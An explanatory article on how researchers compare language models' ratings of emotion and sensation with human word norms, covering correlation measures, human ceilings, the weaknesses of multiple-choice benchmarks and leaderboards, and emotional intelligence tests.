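# Measuring how well language models match human emotion and perception, beyond multiple-choice tests

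## What does it mean for a language model to match human perception?

Perceptual alignment is the degree to which a language model's judgments of emotion, sensation and meaning match the judgments people make. Researchers usually measure it by asking people and the model the same question, such as how pleasant the word *funeral* is on a scale from 1 to 9, and comparing the ratings. The result depends a good deal on which human ratings and which formula they use for the comparison.

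A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) explains the mechanics for readers outside computer science. The model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, *picture* is one token, while *picnic* is two, *pic* and *nic*. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is.

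A model also produces a rating as its next token. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.1 to "3", 0.5 to "4" and 0.4 to "5". A researcher can record the most likely rating, 4, or the probability-weighted average, 4.3.

Most comparisons between models use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their benchmark scores or by people's votes. Conde, González and colleagues (2025) point out in *Psycholinguistic Word Features* that most benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions or other tasks that a computer can score. This works for a sum or a question about tax law, where one answer is correct, but nobody can write an answer key for how exciting the word *robber* is. The nearest substitute is the answers people give when asked, which vary from person to person.

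### Ratings of feeling and sensation

Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013), in *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, recruited US residents online, showed them about 350 words each, and asked them to rate, on a nine-point scale with labeled ends, how they felt while reading each word.

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant something is. To show raters the range of the scale, Warriner and colleagues used words such as *jail*, which had an average valence of 1.91, and *kitten*, which had 7.58. Arousal is how exciting or calming something is. *Statue* had an average arousal of 2.82 and *thrill* had 7.19. Valence and arousal can vary independently. Mohammad (2025), in *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, told raters that a thing can be positive and inactive, like a flower, or negative and active, like a murderer.

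Sensory ratings record how strongly people experience something through a given sense. *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019) covers touch, hearing, smell, taste, vision and sensations inside the body. *Echo* scores high only on hearing. *Lemon* averages 4.45 for taste, on a scale from 0 (not experienced at all with that sense) to 5 (experienced greatly). Researchers publish averages like these for thousands of words and call them word norms. To test a model, they give it the same instructions as the human raters and ask it to answer only with a number.

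### Agreement, spread and preference

"Matches human perception" can mean three different things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

The most common test measures agreement by comparing the model's rating with the human average. In tests by Conde and colleagues, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, gave the taste of *lemon* a rating of 4.49, almost exactly the human average. Gemma-2-9B, a much smaller Google model, gave it 0.01.

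A model can match people's average ratings without reproducing how much those ratings vary. A word can have an average valence of 5 because everybody finds it neutral, or because half the raters love it and half hate it. Disagreement is common. In Warriner and colleagues' ratings, the typical standard deviation (how widely the ratings for one word scatter) was 1.68 points for valence and 2.30 for arousal, and raters disagreed about swear words and sexual terms more than the average ratings for those words would suggest.

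Models' answers tend to vary much less than people's, even when the averages roughly match. In *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine cognition, researchers gave each model the same items repeatedly at a temperature of 1.0. GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the variability found among people, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38% and Claude Opus 10%. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) gives a reason not to treat repeated runs of one model as separate respondents. The runs vary around a single judgment, whereas people's ratings differ because they interpret the question differently. In that experiment, a model chose the top of the scale on every trial that contained the word *only*. Several measures compare whole distributions of ratings, and they can rank models differently from measures based on averages.

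The two questions also interact. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each model-written answer in a set and compared the averages with ratings by models. The models' ratings tracked the human average less well on answers that people disagreed about. A good overall agreement score can therefore come mostly from the answers that people rated similarly.

Matching human perception is also different from giving answers that people like and trust. On the public website Chatbot Arena, visitors ask models questions and vote on the answers. A formula such as the Bradley–Terry model then turns the votes into one strength score per model. Conde and colleagues object that nobody controls the questions or the participants, so the resulting ranking gives little detail about what each model does well. A model could win these votes with warm, clear prose and still rate *lemon* near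 zero for taste. The votes are an even weaker measure of trust, because they record only that a reader enjoyed an answer, and that reader may still check it before acting on it.

None of these results would show that a model feels anything. GPT-4o came within 0.04 points of the human rating for *lemon*, but people have written a great deal about lemons, and a program that predicts text well can recover from that writing how strongly they taste. Human knowledge of words also has other sources. Conde and colleagues remark that knowing the colour purple is more than knowing that it combines red and blue. Some theorists go further and hold that understanding a concept requires the ability to simulate physical experience internally. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) leaves open whether language models have or could acquire such an ability, and ratings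 alone could not settle it. A poor match with human ratings would not show that a model lacks feelings either, since two people who both have feelings can disagree about how exciting *robber* is.

### Three formulas for agreement

Let x be the average human rating of a word and y the model's rating of it, for n words in all. Write x̄ and ȳ for the averages of x and y over those words. The Pearson correlation is

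r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

It runs from −1 to 1 and reaches 1 when the points (x, y) lie exactly on a rising straight line. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks: the lowest-rated word gets rank 1, the next rank 2, and so on. If no two words tie, it simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a word's rank in the human list and its rank in the model's list. The mean absolute error is the average size of the miss, in points on the scale:

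MAE = Σ|y − x| / n

The table below applies all three to five words. All the ratings in it are invented.

| Valence, 1–9 (invented) | People | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| funeral | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| traffic | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| table | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| picnic | 7 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| kitten | 8 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| **Pearson correlation** | | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| **Spearman correlation** | | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
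| **Mean absolute error** | | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Model A rates every word one point too high. The human ratings average 5 and differ from that average by −3, −2, 0, 2 and 3. Model A's ratings average 6 and differ from 6 by the same five numbers. The numerator of the Pearson formula is 9 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 9 = 26 and the denominator is √(26 × 26) = 26, so the correlation is a perfect 1. Yet every rating is wrong, and the mean absolute error is 1 point.

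Model B swaps the order of two neighbouring pairs, which lowers both its correlations, but its ratings are on average closer to the human ones than Model A's. Model C puts the words in the right order but spaces them badly, so it has a perfect Spearman correlation but an imperfect Pearson correlation.

Which model is best depends on the use. Someone who wants the most pleasant words in a list can use Model A and ignore the offset. But Model B is better for flagging every word that people would rate 3 or lower, because it catches *traffic*, which Model A misses.

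*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found such offsets when models graded answers for informativeness on a scale from 1 to 5. On average, GPT-4o graded 0.461 points above the human graders and Claude 0.101 below them. A researcher who knows a constant offset can subtract it, but inconsistent errors are harder to correct. For safety and relevance, the average offsets were modest, at roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points, but subtracting them would not have been enough because the models' grades were unreliable.

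In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) formally separate the two kinds of error. They collected 74.9 million word ratings from ten models and split each rating into an overall mean, a part for the word that all the models share, a constant offset for the model, a part specific to that model and word, and random noise. The constant offset doesn't affect a model's Pearson correlation with people, but the part specific to the model and word does. That part made up 4.8% of the variance for valence and 22.6% for arousal, so the models differ much more in which words they rate as exciting than in which they rate as pleasant.

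Pearson and Spearman correlations can also differ for a reason that has little to do with the model. Most words have almost no taste or smell, so their human ratings cluster near zero. The few words with high ratings then dominate the Pearson correlation. The Spearman correlation uses ranks, so it is affected by even tiny differences among the low ratings, such as 1.01 versus 1.02, that no rater would notice. Conde and colleagues found gaps between the two correlations for taste and smell, and recommend always computing both.

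### The human ceiling

Average human ratings are noisy. Scott, Keitel and colleagues (2018), in *The Glasgow Norms*, collected about 33 ratings per word, and another 33 people would have produced slightly different averages. A correlation between a model's ratings and human ratings therefore needs a reference point, usually the human ceiling, which is the agreement between two independent groups of people.

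Researchers rarely have two full groups, so they make two out of one. They split the raters at random into halves, average the ratings within each half, and correlate the two sets of averages. Mohammad repeated this 1,000 times with different random splits and averaged the results. Each half has only half the raters, though, and so its averages are noisier than those of the full group. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

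corrected r = 2r / (1 + r)

If the halves correlate at 0.80, the estimate for two full-sized groups is 1.6 / 1.8, or about 0.89.

A model that correlates with the human averages at 0.6 does well if the ceiling is 0.65, because a second group of people answering the same question would reach only 0.65, and the model reaches 92% of that. The same correlation is poor if the ceiling is 0.95, since people then agree almost perfectly and the model reaches only 63% of the ceiling.

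Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 models to rate how strongly 751 nouns relate to 14 things such as colour, emotion and time. The average correlation with people's ratings was 0.631 for all the words, against a ceiling of 0.871, and 0.543 for the more abstract half, against a ceiling of 0.751. Both correlations are 72% of their ceiling, so the lower one doesn't necessarily mean that the models are worse at abstract words.

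The ceiling depends on the question and the raters as well as the feature. For arousal, Warriner and colleagues report a split-half reliability of 0.689, while Mohammad reports 0.98 with fewer raters per word. Mohammad excluded raters who did badly on control questions, and asked for the option "that most English speakers will agree with", whereas Warriner and colleagues asked people how they themselves felt. The difference in wording probably explains much of the gap, because people may well agree more about what others would say than about their own reactions. A model with a correlation of 0.65 would seem nearly human compared with Warriner and colleagues' figure, but mediocre compared with Mohammad's.

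A model can score above the human ceiling, although Chlapanis and colleagues describe the ceiling as the most that a noiseless model could expect to reach. The ceiling comes from comparing two groups of people, and both groups' answers contain noise. If a model's predictions contain no noise, its maximum score is the square root of the corrected figure, as *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) sets out. In that study, a model's predictions of differences by political ideology correlated at 0.47 with half of a survey sample, while the two halves correlated with each other at only 0.35. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) also uses the square root, for ratings of images.

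This choice affects how good the model's 0.6 looks. The square roots of 0.65 and 0.95 are 0.81 and 0.97, so the model reaches 74% of the possible maximum in the first case and 62% in the second. It still does better in the first case, but by much less. A model can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other and still fall well short of the possible maximum.

A third standard is the single human rater, which is far easier to beat. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), one trained rater's fluency scores for second-language speech correlated at about 0.62 with the consensus of 80 raters, while the theoretical maximum for a perfect model was 0.99. A model with any correlation between those two figures could be called "better than human", but one at 0.65 would have beaten only a single rater working alone.

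## Why are language models so often tested with multiple-choice questions and ranked on leaderboards?

Multiple-choice questions became the standard test for language models because they are easy to grade. Once one person has written the options and marked the correct one, a computer can grade any number of models. Word norms, by contrast, need dozens of human raters for every word. By 2026 the leading AI companies had largely moved on to long practical tasks. Software can check the results of most of these tasks too, but it usually can't check answers to questions about feeling.

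### From a reading test to language models

The multiple-choice format goes back to the Kansas Silent Reading Test, which Frederick Kelly devised in 1914 as a quick measure of reading comprehension. In 1917 Robert Yerkes tried it on a much larger scale in intelligence tests for the US Army. Scoring was laborious manual work until Benjamin Wood and Reynold Johnson developed automatic grading systems with IBM. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, credit automatic scoring with the format's spread to schools, college admissions and driving tests. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) recall in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that Kelly later warned that such tests reduce learning to a search for shortcuts.

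Researchers first gave computers questions from human exams and later wrote their own. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) starts its history with MCTest, a 2013 benchmark of 660 children's stories with four-option questions. MMLU, from 2020, has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. Early programs usually scored each option separately. Around 2023, researchers began showing models the question and all the options together, as in a human exam. Companies used the results to advertise their models, which encouraged researchers to write more tests of the same kind.

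### How a computer scores an answer

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, use a question about what a desert environment is like. Option B is "lush and tropical", option C is "arid and parched", and the answer key lists C. The simplest scoring method works like this:

1. The software sends the model the question and the lettered options, followed by the word "Answer:".
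2. It reads the probability the model gives to each letter as the next token. Suppose these are 0.20 for A, 0.05 for B, 0.60 for C and 0.15 for D.
3. It takes the most probable letter, C, and compares it with the key. A match earns one point.
4. It divides the total points by the number of questions. With four options, random guessing scores 25% on average.

Some tests score the probability a model gives to each option's full wording instead of its letter. In *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, Cho, So and Lee (2026) found that superficial features of the options affect these scores, even when they are corrected for length. They propose a score that isolates how much the question itself changes the probabilities.

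Letter probabilities don't work when a model reasons in writing before it answers, as most now do, because the letter comes at the end. The software then has to search the text for a phrase such as "Answer: C", or a second model has to extract the choice. In the desert example, one model wrote a few remarks about low rainfall and ended with "The most probable answer may be C." A person and the extraction model both recorded C, but the phrase search found nothing, and A had the highest letter probability.

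Molfese and colleagues had people read 1,000 responses from eight small models and note which option each response chose. The table shows how well each method agreed with those readers, as Cohen's kappa multiplied by 100 (0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect).

| Scoring method | Fixed answer format | No format required | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 94.1 | 74.7 | not applicable |
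| Pattern search | 97.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| Extraction by a model (xFinder-Llama) | 98.4 | 95.8 | 89.7 |
| People with each other | 98.7 | 98.2 | 97.0 |

The choice of method changes the scores. On a corrected version of MMLU, the same step-by-step responses averaged 57.6% with the pattern search and 60.3% with an extraction model. That difference is enough to reorder closely ranked models if some follow the expected format less strictly than others.

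Once someone has fixed the questions and the scoring method, anyone can rerun the test, and each model gets a single percentage. A website can then rank the models by sorting their scores. HELM, from Stanford University, and the Open LLM Leaderboard, from the company Hugging Face, compare many models on the same sets of tasks. Leaderboards have grown large. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analyses a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026, with 421 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. One model can appear several times, with different reasoning settings. Only 96 configurations had a score on every benchmark, so anyone making an overall ranking of all 421 would have to account for many missing scores.

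### How common is multiple choice now?

Balepur and colleagues found that multiple-choice tasks made up 32% of HELM, 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of the Open LLM Leaderboard, three influential collections. In ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, they estimated that only 7.2% of requests asked the model to evaluate something (4.3%) or compare things (2.9%). Nearly all the rest asked it to write something, such as code or an explanation. The data on requests date from 2023, before people commonly gave models long jobs to do on their own, so the mismatch between the tests and how people use models has probably grown.

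The leading laboratories no longer mainly use multiple-choice tests. The results tables in OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, have 40 rows. Only one, GPQA Diamond, is clearly multiple choice, and another, Humanity's Last Exam, mixes multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Most of the others are practical tasks such as repairing software, operating a computer or finding security flaws.

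The main reason is probably that the old tests are now so easy that they barely separate the best models. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and the six models in OpenAI's table score between 92.6% and 96.0%, a difference of about seven questions. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, the same six models score between 19.1% and 57.9%.

Anthropic has also moved away from multiple-choice tests. Its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives a GPQA Diamond score of 94.1%, calls the test saturated and says Anthropic plans to stop reporting it. The card also covers FrontierSWE, which gives a model 20 hours for each of 17 engineering problems. The September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has no section on GPQA Diamond. Its remaining multiple-choice questions are mainly in two multilingual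 tests and a test of social bias.

Multiple-choice tests are still common elsewhere. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no reported MMLU scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, while MMLU was one of the two benchmarks on which Indian models did best. It also warns that a company may leave out a score because of cost or publicity. Researchers in medicine and law still build and study multiple-choice tests.

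The move to practical tasks has done little to help measure perceptual alignment. FrontierCode, a programming benchmark in both companies' results, grades a model's code mainly by running hidden tests on it, and another model does some further checks. It is much harder than a quiz, but it still needs a result that someone can specify in advance. None of the 40 rows in OpenAI's tables compares a model's ratings of emotion or sensation with people's.

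### Changing the order of the options

A model that knows the answer should pick it wherever it appears in the list, but early studies found that models often didn't. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% across benchmarks when they reordered the options, according to *Bits or permutations?* (2026). They suspected that the gaps arose mostly when a model was unsure between its top two or three choices. Other researchers found that models favoured particular option letters.

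Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, repeated the test with newer models. They took 1,140 questions from MMLU and 1,172 from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and rotated the options one place at a time until each had appeared in every position. They counted an answer as changed unless the model chose the same content every time.

| Model | Accuracy on MMLU | Answers that changed, MMLU | Answers that changed, ARC-Challenge |
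|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 20% | 6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 23% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 31% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 55% | 30% |

These changes don't all distort the overall score. When Llama reasoned before answering, 53% of its MMLU answers still changed, about as many as without reasoning. But its accuracy depended much less on the position of the correct option, so its overall score was fairly stable. The standard deviation across positions fell from 5.56 percentage points to 0.81.

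*Bits or permutations?* cites a study of four models, all well behind the best of 2026, in which a preference for certain answer positions was detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that, a model makes too few mistakes for the effect to show. But *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, found that shuffling the options affected even some frontier models, and that for Grok 4 it mattered more than the ordinary randomness between runs. A tester can ask each question with the options in every rotation and take the majority answer, but with four options this takes four times as many runs.

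### Answering from the options alone

Options can give the answer away even when they are shuffled. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question, and tested it on options it had not been trained on. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, where guessing gives 50%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, it scored 41%, where guessing gives 10%. A language model wrote MMLU-Pro's additional wrong options, which seem to have been easy to tell from the correct ones.

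*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) checked whether the position of the correct option could explain such results in legal tests. The researchers hid the text of 400 questions, leaving only the answer options, and put the correct option in each of the four positions in turn. Average accuracy stayed within 2.2 percentage points of its value in the original order, so the clues were in the wording of the options.

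A high score without the question doesn't show that a model relies on such clues when it has the question, and it may not even show that the test is bad. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options and read samples of their written reasoning. All 12 beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Some of the reasoning was shallow. When the hidden question was what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), a model chose "car engine" because the other options belonged in a kitchen. This shortcut no longer worked when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove.

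More often, though, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or worked out the missing question. When a model tried to guess the question on ARC and then chose the right answer, its guess matched the original question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong answer. Working out a question from its answer options takes knowledge, but it is a different skill from answering a question without options.

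Options help in another way when the model can see the question too. To solve 3x + 7 = 22, it can put each option into the equation and keep the one that works. Raman and colleagues measured how much models gain from the options, using 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They compared five ways of presenting a question:

- only the options
- the question with its options
- only the question
- the question first, with the options shown after the model had reasoned
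- a version in which "none of the above" replaced one of the options, sometimes the correct one

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when given the answer options before reasoning than when given only the question. The difference was even larger for reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning before answering.

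Some of this gain is ordinary luck, since a model that can't answer a question can still guess among the options. Raman and colleagues therefore subtract what guessing would add. If A is accuracy with options, F is accuracy without them and k is the number of options, the remaining gain is

E = (A − 1/k) − F × (k − 1)/k

A hypothetical model scores 60% without options and 90% with four. Guessing on the 40% of questions it cannot answer would add 10 points, for a total of 70%. The remaining 20 points are E, the gain from using the options in some better way than guessing.

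Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% when given answer options, while o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, scored 77.34% without them. Picking the option closest to a slightly wrong result explained only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options but wrong without them. Some of the gap may come from grading the written answers with fixed rules, which could have rejected correct answers in an unexpected form.

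Harder wrong options did not reliably solve the problem. For most models, accuracy fell by 2 to 15 points when "none of the above" could replace the correct option. Scores better reflected what models could do without options when the models reasoned before seeing the options. But a reasoning model can start reasoning again once the options appear, so this works best for models that can answer with a single letter. A later version of the paper, *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, adds that the wrong option a model picks often gives a misleading picture of the mistake it made.

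### Answer matching

Removing the options is a more thorough fix. One question used by Balepur and colleagues asks what heat, light and sound are all forms of, with "energy" as one of four options. Without the options, the model has to produce the word itself, and it might write "They're all types of energy" or something longer. Software that looks for an exact match would reject many correct answers.

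In answer matching, a second language model receives the question, the reference answer ("energy") and the first model's response, and checks whether the response means the same as the reference. This is easier than judging whether an answer is true, because it doesn't require knowledge of the subject.

Chandak and colleagues tested the method on MATH, a set of competition problems that existing software can grade reliably. They measured agreement with that software using Scott's π, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Multiple-choice scoring reached only 0.26, mostly because models picked the right option for problems they could not solve without seeing the options. A large model, DeepSeek v3, reached 0.72 when it judged the answers without a reference answer. With the reference answer, even a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97.

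For MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, people graded the responses by hand, and the better models used for answer matching agreed with them about as well as the people agreed with each other. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20% without options, and the best model tested scored about 60%. This result, from a grading method that accepts different wordings, supports Raman and colleagues' finding that options inflate scores. Several openly available models also dropped several places in the rankings. The method cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they had options. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could raise its score by giving vague answers or listing several possibilities.

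The method requires questions with one correct answer, though that answer can be worded in different ways. Many multiple-choice questions don't meet this condition once the options are removed. When Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough and had a unique answer, more than half were dropped, and those left were skewed towards science and mathematics.

Questions about feelings would rarely pass that filter. In an example that Balepur and colleagues reproduce, Ash has failed a test and then made up for it by taking it again, and the test-taker must choose whether Ash will feel relieved, accomplished or proud. The answer key lists "accomplished", but the people who rated the options found "proud" the most plausible. In tests of everyday common sense, people rated an option that the key marked wrong as the most plausible more than 20% of the time. Multiple-choice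 tests of emotional intelligence have the same problem whenever they mark a single feeling as correct.

Answer matching can't fix this question. If a model writes "proud", the matcher compares it with "accomplished" and should reject it, although most people would accept it. The designers could add "proud" and "relieved" to the list of correct answers, but then any of the three would earn full marks, and the score could no longer distinguish a model that predicts most people would say "proud" from one that picks a pleasant feeling at random.

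The problem is even clearer with ratings. The average human arousal rating for *thrill* is 7.19. Model answers of 7 and 2 both fail to match it exactly, though 7 is nearly right and 2 is far off. A matcher could accept near misses, but someone would have to choose a cutoff, and it is simpler to measure the distance directly.

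## Do multiple-choice scores show how a model handles emotion in conversation?

Multiple-choice scores separate weak models from strong ones, and people usually prefer talking to the strong ones. But among models of similar strength, the scores probably don't help much in identifying which one replies best to someone who is upset, though the evidence on this is limited.

### Emotional intelligence tests

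*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) tested six models on five tests that psychologists use to measure emotional intelligence in people. Each model took each test ten times, in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81%, while people in the original validation studies averaged 56%. The lowest-scoring model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged 76%.

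| Test | Task | Basis of the answer key | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone in a bad situation | Experts' judgment | 52% | 78% |
| STEU | Choose the emotion that a situation most likely causes, or the likely cause of an emotion | Appraisal theory | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name the two emotions in a longer story | Typical signs of each emotion, from theory and data | 67% | 85% |
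| GECo Regulation | Choose the two thoughts you would have in a bad moment at work | Research on helpful and harmful ways of coping | 56% | 86% |
| GECo Management | Choose what you would do about another person's emotion at work | Theory of conflict management | 45% | 75% |

None of these keys is based on what most people answered. In one STEU question, a supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the options are joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. Appraisal theory, which derives emotions from how a person judges a situation, points to relief because something unpleasant has stopped. In a GECo Management question, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting. You can listen for a while and risk being late, cancel the meeting and have a coffee with him, or do one of three other things. Each option represents a style of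 handling conflict, such as compromise or avoidance, and the theory behind these styles specifies when each is suitable.

A high score therefore shows that a model's choices agree with experts and psychological theory. It doesn't show perceptual alignment, because a model that answered exactly as the people in these samples did would score 56%. A model that scores 81% picks the keyed answer more often than they did, and to that extent it is less like them. Still, models tended to do better on the questions that more people got right, which is some sign of similarity.

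The comparison with people is also a little unfair. In the two GECo tests, people choose what they themselves would think or do, so someone who admits to brooding over a boss's criticism loses points. The models were told to choose the correct option. These two tests have the largest gaps between models and people, at 30 percentage points each, compared with 18 for STEU and GEMOK-Blends. In addition, most of the people in the samples were students.

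Memorization could explain part of the models' scores, because the full question lists for three of the tests are online and may have been in the training data. But it probably doesn't explain all of them. Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write 105 new scenarios with options and answer keys. People who compared these with the original scenarios found no close match for 88% of them. When 467 people took both an original test and its new version, they averaged 62% on the originals and 63% on the new ones, and the two scores correlated at 0.46. But people scored 93% on the new version of STEM, which was far too easy, and only 47% on the new GEMOK-Blends, compared with 68% on the original.

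Even if memory played no part, the multiple-choice format would still make the task easier than a conversation. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, the team's summary for a wider audience, gives an example in which Alex suddenly feels afraid on the way home from work. The possible causes are forgotten office keys, laughter, a barking dog behind a fence and footsteps in a dark alley. The question names the emotion and includes the right cause, the footsteps, among the options. A frightened friend may not mention the fear or its cause, and the summary says that performance in messier, real conversations remains unclear.

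Schlegel and colleagues are optimistic about how models will handle emotion in conversation. They argue that people often handle emotions less well than they could because they are tired or in a bad mood, whereas a model can perform at its best every time. This assumes that a model that picks the right option will also write the right reply.

### When people disagree with the answer key

The psychologists' tests at least base their answer keys consistently on theory. Many benchmarks for language models instead rely on a vote by a few people. The question about Ash's retaken test comes from one of these, Social IQa, which originally set its answer key by a majority of five votes.

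Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, checked 125 questions from Social IQa and 125 from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. They showed people one option at a time and asked how plausible it was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each option, and nobody rated two options for the same question. For Ash, the ratings were:

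| Ash will feel | Five ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| relieved | 5, 2, 5, 5, 4 | 4.2 |
| accomplished (the keyed answer) | 4, 2, 5, 2, 5 | 3.6 |
| proud | 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 4.8 |

A person could easily have all three feelings at once. The order is also fragile. Without the one rater who gave "relieved" a 2, its average would be 4.75, almost the same as for "proud". A test with one correct answer gives full marks for one of these feelings and none for the others, even though the differences between their ratings are small.

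In both benchmarks, the ratings and the key disagreed on 22.4% of the questions. Some of this disagreement is noise from having only five raters, but many of the questions had visible faults, such as more than one reasonable reading. When Palta and colleagues showed people all the options together, as in the original test, the majority chose the keyed answer more than 87% of the time. So people asked to pick one answer will usually agree on the keyed one, even where they find another nearly as plausible or more so.

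The disputed questions distort comparisons between models. On the Social IQa questions where the ratings agreed with the answer key, GPT-4 scored 89.9% and Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model, scored 67.4%. On the 28 questions where the ratings and the key disagreed, both models scored 53.8%. People scored 71.2% on those 28 questions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the models' low scores.

Palta and colleagues also had the models rate each option separately, which needs no answer key. On Social IQa, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.26 for Llama 2 7B. This method also gives a model credit for rating both "relieved" and "proud" as likely when both are.

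### Recognizing an emotion and replying to it

A multiple-choice test with a perfect answer key could still be a poor guide to how a model handles emotion in conversation. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from 2025 on both emotion recognition and their replies. Their benchmark, FACET, has 480 items in both English and Chinese. Language models drafted most of the items, and a team of psychologists and psychotherapists selected and revised them.

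Answer keys exist for 300 items, 60 for each of five tasks. In three tasks, the model picks from a list of 62 emotions to name one that someone expresses openly, find one that someone hides behind sarcasm or politeness, or predict what someone will feel. In the fourth, it chooses the most suitable way to act in an awkward social situation, and in the fifth, it rates suicide risk on a five-level scale.

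The other items are messages from a user, to which the model writes a single reply. A judge then compares two models' replies to the same message on one of five qualities: matching the user's tone, showing understanding, helping the user explore a feeling, helping the user cope with it, and sounding natural. A rating system converts the results into one number per model. These are the English results:

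| Model | Score on keyed items | Rank | Dialogue rating | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.4% | 1 | 1,041 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 53.8% | 2 | 949 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.4% | 3 | 1,079 | 6 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 49.7% | 4 | 1,080 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 47.1% | 5 | 1,089 | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 46.9% | 6 | 1,263 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 44.0% | 7 | 1,164 | 2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 43.7% | 8 | 1,150 | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.8% | 9 | 891 | 9 |

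GPT-5 came second on the keyed items but eighth in dialogue. Excluding draws, it won only 1.43% of its English comparisons with Kimi K2, which came sixth on the keyed items but first in dialogue. Kimi K2 also had the lowest English score of the nine models for finding hidden emotions.

The differences between the two ranks, squared and added up, come to 158. The Spearman correlation is therefore

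ρ = 1 − (6 × 158) / (9 × 80) = −0.32

The Chinese scores give −0.30. Taken at face value, models that were better at the keyed items wrote slightly worse replies.

Nine models are far too few to establish that. If the two rankings were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 40% of the time. The result also depends heavily on which models are included. The English correlation would be −0.88 without Qwen3, which is last on both lists, and −0.24 without GPT-5. With all nine models, a rough 95% interval is about −0.8 to 0.4, so there could be no relationship, or even a modest positive one. A strong positive relationship, which you would need to choose a chatbot by its test score, looks unlikely.

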